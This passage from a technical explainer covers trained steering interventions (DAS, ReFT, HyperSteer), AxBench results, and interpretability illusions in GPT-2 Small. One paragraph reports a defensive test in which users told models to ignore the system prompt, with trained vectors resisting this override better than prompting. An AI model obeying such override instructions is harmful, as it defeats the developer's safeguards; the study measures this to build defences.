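Researchers choose the site where gradient descent trains an intervention. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a search over 16 layers in two Llama models, with several stopping points for training, to find good BiPO vectors for making a model seek a relationship with its user. The token positions matter too. Bao and colleagues trained some vectors to act on every token and others to act on only a few prompt tokens, and found that the best directions for the two were different. A trained vector therefore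 solves a particular training problem, and one concept may have several solutions even at one layer.

### Training a subspace

Distributed alignment search optimizes only the subspace. The values still come from a source run, so the method is suitable for testing a hypothesis about a variable.

A small network by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows why a search over directions is necessary. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden state is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees:

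$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. We might guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. To test this, take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1), so the algorithm predicts True. But copying $h_1$ from source to base gives the state (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the network answers False.

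The hypothesis is right, but the guess about where the network stores the variable is not. The state's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly $x_1$. Interchanging that component turns the base state into the state for (1, 1), whose entries sum to 1.88, and the network outputs True.

DAS finds such directions by training. Let the $k$ perpendicular directions be the rows of a matrix $R$, so that $R = P^\top$ in the earlier interchange formula:

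$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^\top(R h_s - R h_b).$$

For each training example, the researcher draws a base and a source and runs the hypothesised algorithm with the relevant variable swapped. The algorithm's output is the counterfactual label, the answer the model should give if the hypothesis is true. The researcher then runs the model on the source, saves its state, runs the model on the base with the edit, and computes the cross-entropy $-\log p(\text{counterfactual label})$. Training updates only $R$. An ordinary gradient step would stop the rows of $R$ from being perpendicular, so implementations compute $R$ from other parameters in a way that keeps them perpendicular.

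Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network they had trained on the earlier equality task with two pairs of objects. The hypothesis that the network computes both equalities reached an IIA of 97% in a layer with 16 neurons, using two rotated coordinates per variable. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. The rival hypothesis that a layer stores the identity of the first object never exceeded 55%, close to chance. Since DAS had the same freedom in both cases, the difference between the two hypotheses is evidence about the network. However, the figures are the best of three runs on the training data, so they show how well a rotation can fit those data more than how well it would work on new pairs.

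Even a perfect score may not establish which variable a subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on sentence pairs where the answer depends on whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved like the implication, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation inside that subspace could isolate the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97%. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave about 51%, so that network did seem to store the relation itself.

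Plain DAS requires the researcher to choose $k$. For states with 1,024 numbers, that could mean up to 1,024 separate training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS to learn the size as well. It trains a full rotation of the state and gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its value comes from the source. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, the weight is

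$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\tau}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\tau}\right).$$

The boundaries are trainable, and the temperature $\tau$ falls during training. With $b_2 = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, the second factor alone gives coordinate 2 a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 4 a weight of 0.27, so the gradient indicates whether moving the boundary would help. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are nearly 1 and 0, and the researchers round them to exactly 1 or 0 for the final test.

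One test used Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, which had to say whether a price lay within a range. One hypothesis has two variables: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. For example, if the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the answer is No for both a base price of $9.50 and a source price of $1.00. Copying the source's second variable into the base should give Yes, because the base price is above the lower bound and the source price is below the upper bound. Alpaca answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, and the IIA for this hypothesis reached at least that level. IIA peaked at about 72% for two rival algorithms, one using the midpoint of the range and one storing the range as a unit, compared with about 60% for random rotations.

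The rotation matrix alone has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. Because its columns must be perpendicular, only about half of those entries can vary freely. Grant and colleagues describe a more general version of DAS in which any invertible function can replace the rotation, which allows still more freedom.

### Training the target as well

Representation fine-tuning starts from the DAS formula. *ReFT* (2024) introduces its main variant, LoReFT, by replacing the source value $Rh_s$ with a trained function of the model's current state:

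$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

$R$ still determines which subspace to overwrite. $W$, a matrix of the same shape, and $b$, a vector with one number per row, determine what to write there, so no source run is needed.

A small calculation shows how close the two methods are. Let $h = (2, 1)$ and $R = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $Rh = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. We want to set this coordinate to 5. The difference is 3, and the edit gives

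$$(2, 1) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4).$$

In DAS, the 5 comes from a source run, such as one with state (3, 4), since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. In LoReFT, it comes from trained parameters, such as $W = (1, 1)$ and $b = 2$, which give 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The later layers receive the same state either way.

DAS and LoReFT give different results when the input changes. For a new base state (1, 0), DAS with the same source sets the coordinate to 5 again, while LoReFT sets it to 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If the coordinate lies between 0 and 6 on all real texts, DAS can only write values in that range, whereas LoReFT can write 500 if that lowers the loss.

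A second variant, DiReFT, drops both the subtraction and the requirement of perpendicular rows:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b).$$

DiReFT adds to the state instead of setting a coordinate. It is mathematically more general than LoReFT, which is the special case where $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$. When $W_1 = 0$, DiReFT adds the constant vector $W_2^\top b$, which is an ordinary steering vector. The three edits therefore differ in which parts of one formula training may adjust.

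For text generation, both variants use the language-modelling loss with the desired output as the target. They usually edit a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, in several layers, and leave the generated tokens alone. The edits still affect the response because later tokens attend to the edited ones.

An edit with $r$ rows has $2rn + r$ numbers. With $r = 8$ and $n = 4{,}096$, that is 65,544. One such edit in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers makes about 2.1 million, or 0.031% of the model's parameter count. The usual comparison is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small additions to its weight matrices. On the same model, LoRA trained about 27 times as many numbers (0.826% of the parameter count) but scored lower on a set of commonsense tests.

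### Training a network that produces vectors

All these methods need new training for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single network to turn a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a vector. The researcher adds this vector to the states of the frozen model. The loss is again language modelling on the steered output, and its gradient passes back through the frozen model and the vector to the network that produced the vector.

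Sun and colleagues compared three versions. One receives only the description, so it always returns the same vector for a concept. Another also receives the user's prompt as text. The best version can attend to the steered model's states on the prompt, so the direction of a concept's vector varies with the prompt. The second network is a trainable copy of the steered model without its later layers, which makes this by far the largest of the interventions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a newer related method, FLAS, which learns a flow through the space of states for each concept instead of producing a vector.

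After training on about 16,000 descriptions, HyperSteer's network often produces a working vector for a description it has never received. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the result suggests that vectors for different concepts follow some pattern. The pattern could lie in how the steered model represents concepts, or only in which added vectors change its output.

| Intervention | Trained numbers | Typical size |
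|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $n$ | 4,096 |
| DAS with $k$ directions | $kn$ | 4,096 for one direction |
| LoReFT or DiReFT, one edit of rank $r$ | $2rn + r$ | 8,193 for rank 1 |
| LoReFT across LLaMA-7B | 32 edits of rank 8 | 2.1 million |
| Boundless DAS | $n^2$, plus boundaries | 16.8 million |
| HyperSteer | A shortened copy of the model | Billions for larger models |

### Finding or creating

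DAS was a way to locate a variable that a model already computes. Almost the same formula, with a trained target in place of the source value, became a way to teach a model new tasks. So we can't tell from successful training alone whether we found something in the model or added something to it.

A memory test in *ReFT* illustrates the problem with an edit that overwrites a single coordinate at the last token of a short prompt, in one layer of LLaMA-7B. The edit has 4,097 trained numbers, 4,096 for the direction and one for the value. After training, the model could recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error. The book was very likely in the model's training data, so the edit may have mostly triggered a memory. Recall was much worse when the book's words were in random order, which supports this explanation. But the edit could also make the model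 produce sequences of up to 128 random tokens, which the model could not have memorized beforehand. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 128-token random sequence contains about 1,900 bits of information. The edit can hold that much, since 4,097 numbers at 16 bits each come to more than 65,000 bits.

In both cases the loss falls and the model recites the text. We can only tell the two results apart because we know what was probably in the training data, and for most behaviours we don't know that. A LoReFT edit with roughly 260,000 numbers made Llama-2 7B, which had no training as an assistant, follow instructions well. Perhaps the model had already learned from its training text how people answer questions, and the edit only made it do so consistently. *ReFT* suggests that such edits may create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones, but does not settle which.

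DAS also has this problem when it is trained on very little data, even though every value it writes comes from a real run. With one base, one source and a single trained direction, the edited state can land anywhere on a sphere that has the base state and the source state at opposite ends, depending on the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that sphere contains an enormous variety of states, and training can pick whichever one gives the desired output. DAS is limited by the requirement that one direction give the right answer for thousands of different pairs, including pairs where the right answer is neither the base's nor the source's. The strength of the evidence from a DAS result therefore depends on how many such pairs there are, how varied they are, and whether the direction also works on pairs held out of training.

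## How much more control do optimized interventions give?

On AxBench, a benchmark used in many recent steering studies, trained vectors score on average two to three times as high as difference-of-means vectors. The best trained vectors now beat a written instruction on some models. However, part of the lead over difference of means arises because the usual difference of means is a poor estimate. Steering strongly enough to put a topic into every answer can also ruin a model's arithmetic.

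### The AxBench comparison

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues proposed comparing interventions by how often the intended concept appears in the edited model's text, which they called intervention success, and by how coherent that text is. Newer benchmarks still measure the tradeoff between control and damage, but they cover far more concepts and also test whether the model does what the user asked.

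*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts at each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The concepts are short descriptions taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones.

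AxBench tests concept detection and steering separately. In the detection test, most methods score a passage by computing $h^\top v$ at each token. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense to make the test harder.

In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions with the vector added. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

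$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, while an excellent answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. For each vector, the researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength on five of them and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | What determines it | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
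| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training on the output | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Training on the output | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training on the output | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | States and labels | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | States | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | States and labels | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | Training on the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |

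ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) was new in this study. It uses one vector $w$ of length one for both tests. At token $i$, the detection score is $a_i = \max(0, h_i^\top w)$. During training, the edit is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \bar{a}\,w,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the $k$ largest scores in the text. If the scores are 0, 6, 1, 8 and 0 and $k = 2$, every state moves by 7 along $w$. The loss combines the language-modelling loss with a penalty on the scores outside the top $k$, here the 1. The vector therefore has to make text about the concept more likely and respond strongly to only a few tokens. After training, researchers add $w$ at a strength of their choice, exactly as they would a difference of means.

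ReFT-r1 and the difference of means are a fair pair to compare because both add one vector at the same site, both come from the same 144 examples, and they detect concepts about equally well. ReFT-r1's steering score is 2.3 times as high, which is good evidence that training on the output adds control. The difference of means does poorly in absolute terms. Its score of 0.239 is what a method would get if 12% of its answers had full marks and all the others had a zero on at least one criterion.

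A vector that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. The probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than a sparse-autoencoder feature. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detects each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914. A vector could therefore pass it by tracking typical vocabulary, which may not be what later layers use when the model writes about the concept.

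### Better training

The lowest steering score in the table also belongs to a trained vector, so training alone does not guarantee a high score. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, drawing random strengths during training, instead of fixing the strength at 1, raised the score from 0.072 to 0.663. Bao and colleagues, who train the strength together with the direction, reached 0.736 with the same language-modelling loss. Switching from that loss to the RePS preference loss had a smaller effect, raising the score from 0.663 to 0.756.

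| Intervention | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | – |
| Language-modelling loss, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss, four prompt tokens only | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

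The vectors in the fifth row come from Bao and colleagues, who edit only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. These vectors beat prompting on two of the three models, though the Qwen column covers only 100 concepts. Prompting still scores higher on other models. In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-27B with a different set of 100 concepts and longer answers, and the RePS vector scored 1.269 compared with 1.547 for prompting.

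More trainable parameters don't guarantee more control. On the same 27B model, LoReFT edits in four layers scored 0.436 with the RePS loss, about a third of the score for one vector. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for training settings might help LoReFT. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (late 2026), an adapter that only shifts the model's states scored nearly as high as LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B (0.867 against 0.914). LoRA had scored about 0.64 on this model in the original AxBench study, so the training set-up can matter more than the type of intervention.

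Another 2026 approach trains the intervention to imitate prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same response with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and subtracted the states. The instruction changed some tokens' states a lot and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their edit therefore computes a strength for each token from its state:

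$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\, w^\top h_i + b)\,v.$$

One version of the training minimises the squared distance between the edited states and the states the instruction produces, at the edited layer and all later ones. This objective is target-aimed in the first section's sense, because overshooting the instruction's effect raises the loss. Heyman and Vandeputte report better results than existing steering methods, especially among highly coherent answers, and results that compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. For some attributes, though, they got better control by maximising the likelihood of the response and letting the intermediate states differ from those the instruction produces.

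Trained vectors have a clearer advantage over prompting when a user tries to override the developer's instructions (the system prompt). Wu and colleagues tested 20 rules about what a model must not do in its answers, while users told it to ignore the system prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector scored 0.870 for suppressing the forbidden behaviour. A system prompt scored 0.427 when placed before the user's message and 0.171 when placed after it. Larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's, so prompting became a weaker defence as models grew. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vectors did. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a difference of means resists attacks equally well.

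### Better hand-specified vectors

A difference of means is only one hand-specified method, and a good one is harder to compute from the AxBench data. The responses with the concept answer different instructions from the responses without it, so the two sets can also differ in topic and style.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove such confounds without gradient descent. They compute the mean state for each of many concepts and the average of these means, $\mu_G$. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how widely its texts' states spread around $\mu_G$ in every direction. To steer towards concept $t$, they form

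$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S},$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average spread of the other concepts and $r$ sets how much it counts. The eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which $t$ varies most compared with the others. The steering vector is the part of $\mu_t - \mu_G$ that lies along the top $k$ of them.

The earlier four-state example shows how this works. The states with the concept are (3, 1) and (5, 1), the states without it are (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the difference of means, (3, −1), includes a stray −1. With $r = 1$,

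$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector is (1, 0), so keeping one direction gives the vector (1.5, 0) and removes the stray component.

In a test on ten AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The score of an ordinary mean vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85. With the extra step, the score was 0.543 and the similarity 0.07. On the full set of AxBench concepts they used, the method scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for prompting.

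These gains suggest that poor estimation explains a good part of the original gap between trained and hand-specified vectors. We can't tell how much, because the study used a different judge from AxBench and included no vectors trained by gradient descent. The researchers also chose $k$ and $r$ for each concept by how well the output scored. With both fixed in advance, the score on Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, so about 60% of the gain over the difference of means remained.

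Steering with sparse-autoencoder features also works better when researchers choose the features more carefully. AxBench relied on automatic labels, which are often inaccurate. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches, tuned the steering strength for each one, and reached scores close to AxBench's LoRA results on Gemma-2-9B. Part of the improvement comes from simpler concepts, such as "baseball", since prompting also scored higher on them. But steering nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Most of the improvement remained without the one selection step that used a feature's effect on the output.

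Trained vectors lead by less in some comparisons. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education. For "Understand", the difference of means scored 0.752, while two gradient-based methods scored 0.907 and 0.950, which is 21% and 26% higher. For "Remember", which requires a model to stop elaborating, every method scored below 0.51.

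### What strong steering costs

In AxBench, increasing the intervention's strength made the models follow instructions less well with every method. The concept score mostly kept rising with strength in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given level of instruction-following, so its lead over the difference of means isn't just the result of a stronger intervention.

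The damage can appear suddenly. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports a difference-of-means vector whose success rate rose from 9% at a strength of 4 to 57% at 6 and 86% at 8, while the share of degenerate text rose from 0% to 4% and then 15%. The results also depend heavily on the examples used to build the vector. The study ranked examples by Min-K%++, a score used to guess whether a text was in a model's training data. At a strength of 8, a vector built from the top 128 examples succeeded 52% of the time and produced degenerate text 48% of the time, while one built from the bottom 128 succeeded 79% of the time and produced no degenerate text.

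Fluent text can still hide a loss of ability. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards 50 concepts and gave it short versions of two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of arithmetic word problems. The vectors in this table used the preference loss:

| Condition | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Vector added at every token | 39.2% | 6.9% |
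| Vector added at four prompt tokens | 59.2% | 79.2% |

When prompted to include unrelated concepts, the model did so well and still solved 93.4% of the arithmetic problems, so mentioning a concept doesn't have to prevent arithmetic. Adding a vector at every token also changes the states the model uses to work out each step, which may be why arithmetic suffers so much more than general knowledge. The test didn't include a difference-of-means vector, so it doesn't show whether the damage is specific to trained vectors or whether any equally strong vector would cause it.

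Editing only a few tokens may steer small models less effectively when the prompt is long. The arithmetic prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, far longer than AxBench's usual instructions. On these prompts, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.39 for steering with four-token vectors and 0.70 with vectors added at every token, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.08 with four-token vectors and 0.90 with vectors added at every token. Vectors added at every token were also the most resistant when users asked the model to avoid the concept. There was a trade-off between this resistance and general ability, and reducing the vectors' strength did not remove it.

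The training examples can cause some of these problems because they show the model including the concept but don't teach it to balance the concept against the user's request. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for every prompt token and vectors for four prompt tokens. The vectors for every token scored higher on the concept (1.58 against 1.33) but lower overall (0.88 against 1.16).

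### Data and computation

Trained vectors need few examples. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 could steer with as few as three examples with the concept and three without. In the earlier layers, scores rose with more data and then levelled off. The full set of 144 examples cost less than one cent per concept. AxBench did not compare ReFT-r1 with a difference of means on very small datasets, so it is unclear whether averaging works better there.

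Finding good training settings can take more computation than training a vector. Wu and colleagues ran 72 trials for each combination of loss and intervention on the smaller Gemma models and 168 on the larger ones, though they could then reuse the chosen settings for every concept. A difference of means avoids these trials but still needs a layer and a strength. In the study by Robertson and colleagues, testing one layer and strength requires 100 generated answers, so the full 50 trials require 5,000 answers per concept. For a single concept, a carefully tuned difference of means may therefore take at least as much computation as a trained vector.

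AxBench also tested whether a model could predict a ReFT-r1 vector from a concept's description, without any examples of the concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the predicted vectors scored 0.466 for steering, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained on the concepts and 0.322 for the difference of means. Since the predicted vectors weren't fitted to examples of the concept, their success must come from a pattern that trained vectors share across concepts and that averaging misses. However, that pattern may only describe which directions are effective.

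### When one direction is enough

GRACE, the method of Robertson and colleagues, examines the states before any steering and estimates how difficult a concept will be to steer with one direction. Suppose five pairs of contrasting prompts are each applied to 100 questions. Each combination gives a difference vector, which the researchers scale to length one. Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine similarity between vectors from the same question, and $A$ the average over all pairs of vectors. The concept's granularity is

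$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

If two questions have two vectors each, with both vectors for the first question pointing at 0° and both for the second at 60°, then $\gamma = 1$. Two of the six possible pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0.5, so $A = 0.67$ and $G = 1.5$. The average vector points at 30°, so it fits neither question exactly. If all four vectors pointed the same way, $G$ would be 1 and the average would fit both questions.

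Across 20 concepts and three models, concepts with higher granularity took more trials to steer well, with a correlation of 0.44. After a thorough search, steering matched or beat prompting on concepts with low granularity but did worse on those with high granularity. So one direction is often enough when it is stable across questions. But granularity is only a rough guide, because it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the number of trials.

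Better prompts can't remove most of the variation in direction. Robertson and colleagues attributed 42% of it to the question, 16% to the wording of the contrasting prompts, and the remaining 42% to particular combinations of the two. The concepts that vary most with the question were also broadly the same across models. An intervention that adapts to the input, as the best version of HyperSteer does, should have an advantage on these concepts.

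Evaluations on a few datasets can hide these differences. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) compared four hand-specified methods on eight datasets and several models, and found that a method's overall success often came from only some of the datasets.

### Where the hand-specified vector holds its own

The difference of means beat BiPO vectors at three of the four AxBench sites, though at one of them only by 0.178 to 0.173. It beat the vector trained at a fixed strength at all four. The likely reasons are BiPO's tie to the original model during training and the other vector's fixed training strength, neither of which affects a difference of means.

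In the first section's sentiment experiments, DAS kept its lead on real reviews, so they don't support the idea that hand-specified vectors cope better with unfamiliar inputs. A difference of means can also overfit, as the topic experiment showed, even though it isn't optimized to produce the desired output.

A hand-specified vector can work well when there is an obvious state to imitate. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies vectors that make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London. The hand-specified vector is the average state on "London" minus the average state on the codename, and it is added at the codename's last token. In early layers, it performed well on the test questions without any training on the output. The model may still be looking up what the name refers to at these layers, so replacing the name's representation could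 be enough.

### What a steering score measures

Comparing scores from different studies is risky because scores can depend on which model judges the responses. Robertson and colleagues had three language models judge the same 88,000 responses, and the average concept scores were 59, 48 and 40 out of 100. The judges ranked the settings in mostly the same order, so rankings within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the requested topic but got no points for it.

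Results also depend on the scoring formula. Robertson and colleagues average the concept score and the coherence score, so a perfectly coherent answer that ignores the concept gets 50 out of 100. AxBench would give the same answer 0. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect at which fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. A method that steers weakly will look better under the first formula than under the other two.

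All of these measures depend only on the text the model produces. In the codename experiments, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the hand-specified vector, even though both could make the model treat the codename as the real thing. Vectors trained from different random starts also differed considerably from one another. A benchmark that scores only the answers would count all of these vectors as successes, including any that work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

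## Can a learned direction work through a pathway the model does not use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interchanging a learned direction can change the answer as predicted even if later layers do not use information carried by that direction. One part of the direction can supply the information while the other part changes the answer, even though the model never connects the two. They called this an interpretability illusion and used DAS to find an example in GPT-2 Small. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that the evidence for such illusions in real language models was weak, and that they would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network.

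### How two useless directions make an effective one

An interchange along $v$ can change the answer only if the base and source states differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ affects the later computation. These two properties can come from different components of $v$. A *disconnected* direction varies with the input but does not affect later computation. A *dormant* direction can change the output but barely varies on natural inputs. Interchanging along either alone does almost nothing, because each lacks one of the two properties.

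Now take one of each, perpendicular and of length one, and mix them equally:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $\delta = v_{\text{disc}}^\top \Delta$ be its size along the disconnected direction. The dormant direction does not vary, so $v_{\text{dorm}}^\top\Delta = 0$ and $v^\top\Delta = \delta/\sqrt2$. The interchange therefore adds

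$$v\,v^\top\Delta = \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{disc}} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

The first term has no effect, because no later part of the model uses it. The second term pushes the state along the dormant direction, where natural inputs never move it, by an amount whose size and sign depend on the source input. The answer can then follow the source input just as it would if $v$ carried a variable the model uses.

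If $v$ lies at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the push along the dormant direction is $\delta\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, when $v$ is an equal mix of the two. Training that rewards a larger effect would therefore favour directions that are about half disconnected.

### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It multiplies the input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$, then applies the output weights (0, 2, 1):

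$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden number is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it is 0 on every input but has an output weight of 2. The third seems to produce the whole output. Suppose we patch from the source $x' = 5$ into the base $x = 1$. Their hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4).

| Interchange along | State after the edit | Output |
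|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The plane containing both | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The difference has a component of $4/\sqrt2$ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the edit adds (2, 2, 0) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The extra 4 comes from the second number, which no input changes.

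Patching the whole plane spanned by the first two numbers has no effect, although that plane contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching the plane sets the second number to its value in the source run, which is 0, while patching only that direction sets it to a value it has in neither run.

### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification to test whether this happens in a real model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last token that mostly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and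 copy it to the output.

The source sentence has the two names in the opposite order: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is still "Mary", but the position signal now marks the first name as the one to avoid. The first name in the base sentence is Mary, so copying only this signal into the base run should make the model answer "John". Neither unpatched run gives that answer, so a patch can't succeed by copying a finished answer.

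Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token, and another inside the layer-8 MLP, on the 3,072 activations that it projects back to the 768-dimensional residual stream. This MLP lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but the circuit analysis had found no significant contribution from it.

The main measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averaged about 3.3 without intervention. A decrease of 100% means the two names are equally likely on average, and a larger decrease puts the repeated name ahead. The table also gives IIA, which here is the share of sentences that the model completes with the repeated name after the patch.

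| Patch at the last token | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
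| The same without its null-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it can't affect the MLP's output. The DAS direction in the MLP had a part of length 0.65 in the null space and a part of length 0.75 outside it. The null-space part distinguished the two name orders much better than the other part.

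Removing the null-space part of the direction reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. An interchange along the remaining part, rescaled to length one, gives that direction its actual value from the source run, so that value accounts for only a small effect. The larger effect requires a change whose size comes from the null-space part, which later layers can't read. Copying the whole MLP vector didn't shift the model toward the repeated name, and slightly increased its confidence in the correct one.

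Makelov and colleagues also looked at what the MLP wrote to the residual stream. Without intervention, its contribution to the position signal depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite direction.

The test sentences used different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences, so memorised names don't explain the effect. A 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the same MLP also reduced the logit difference by 62%, so the effect doesn't come from forcing a larger representation into one dimension. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into a null-space part and a remainder, and patched the 200-dimensional space spanned by all the parts. This larger space contains the original one, but the effect fell to 17%, much as patching the whole plane removes the effect in the toy network.

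### A direction that passed further tests

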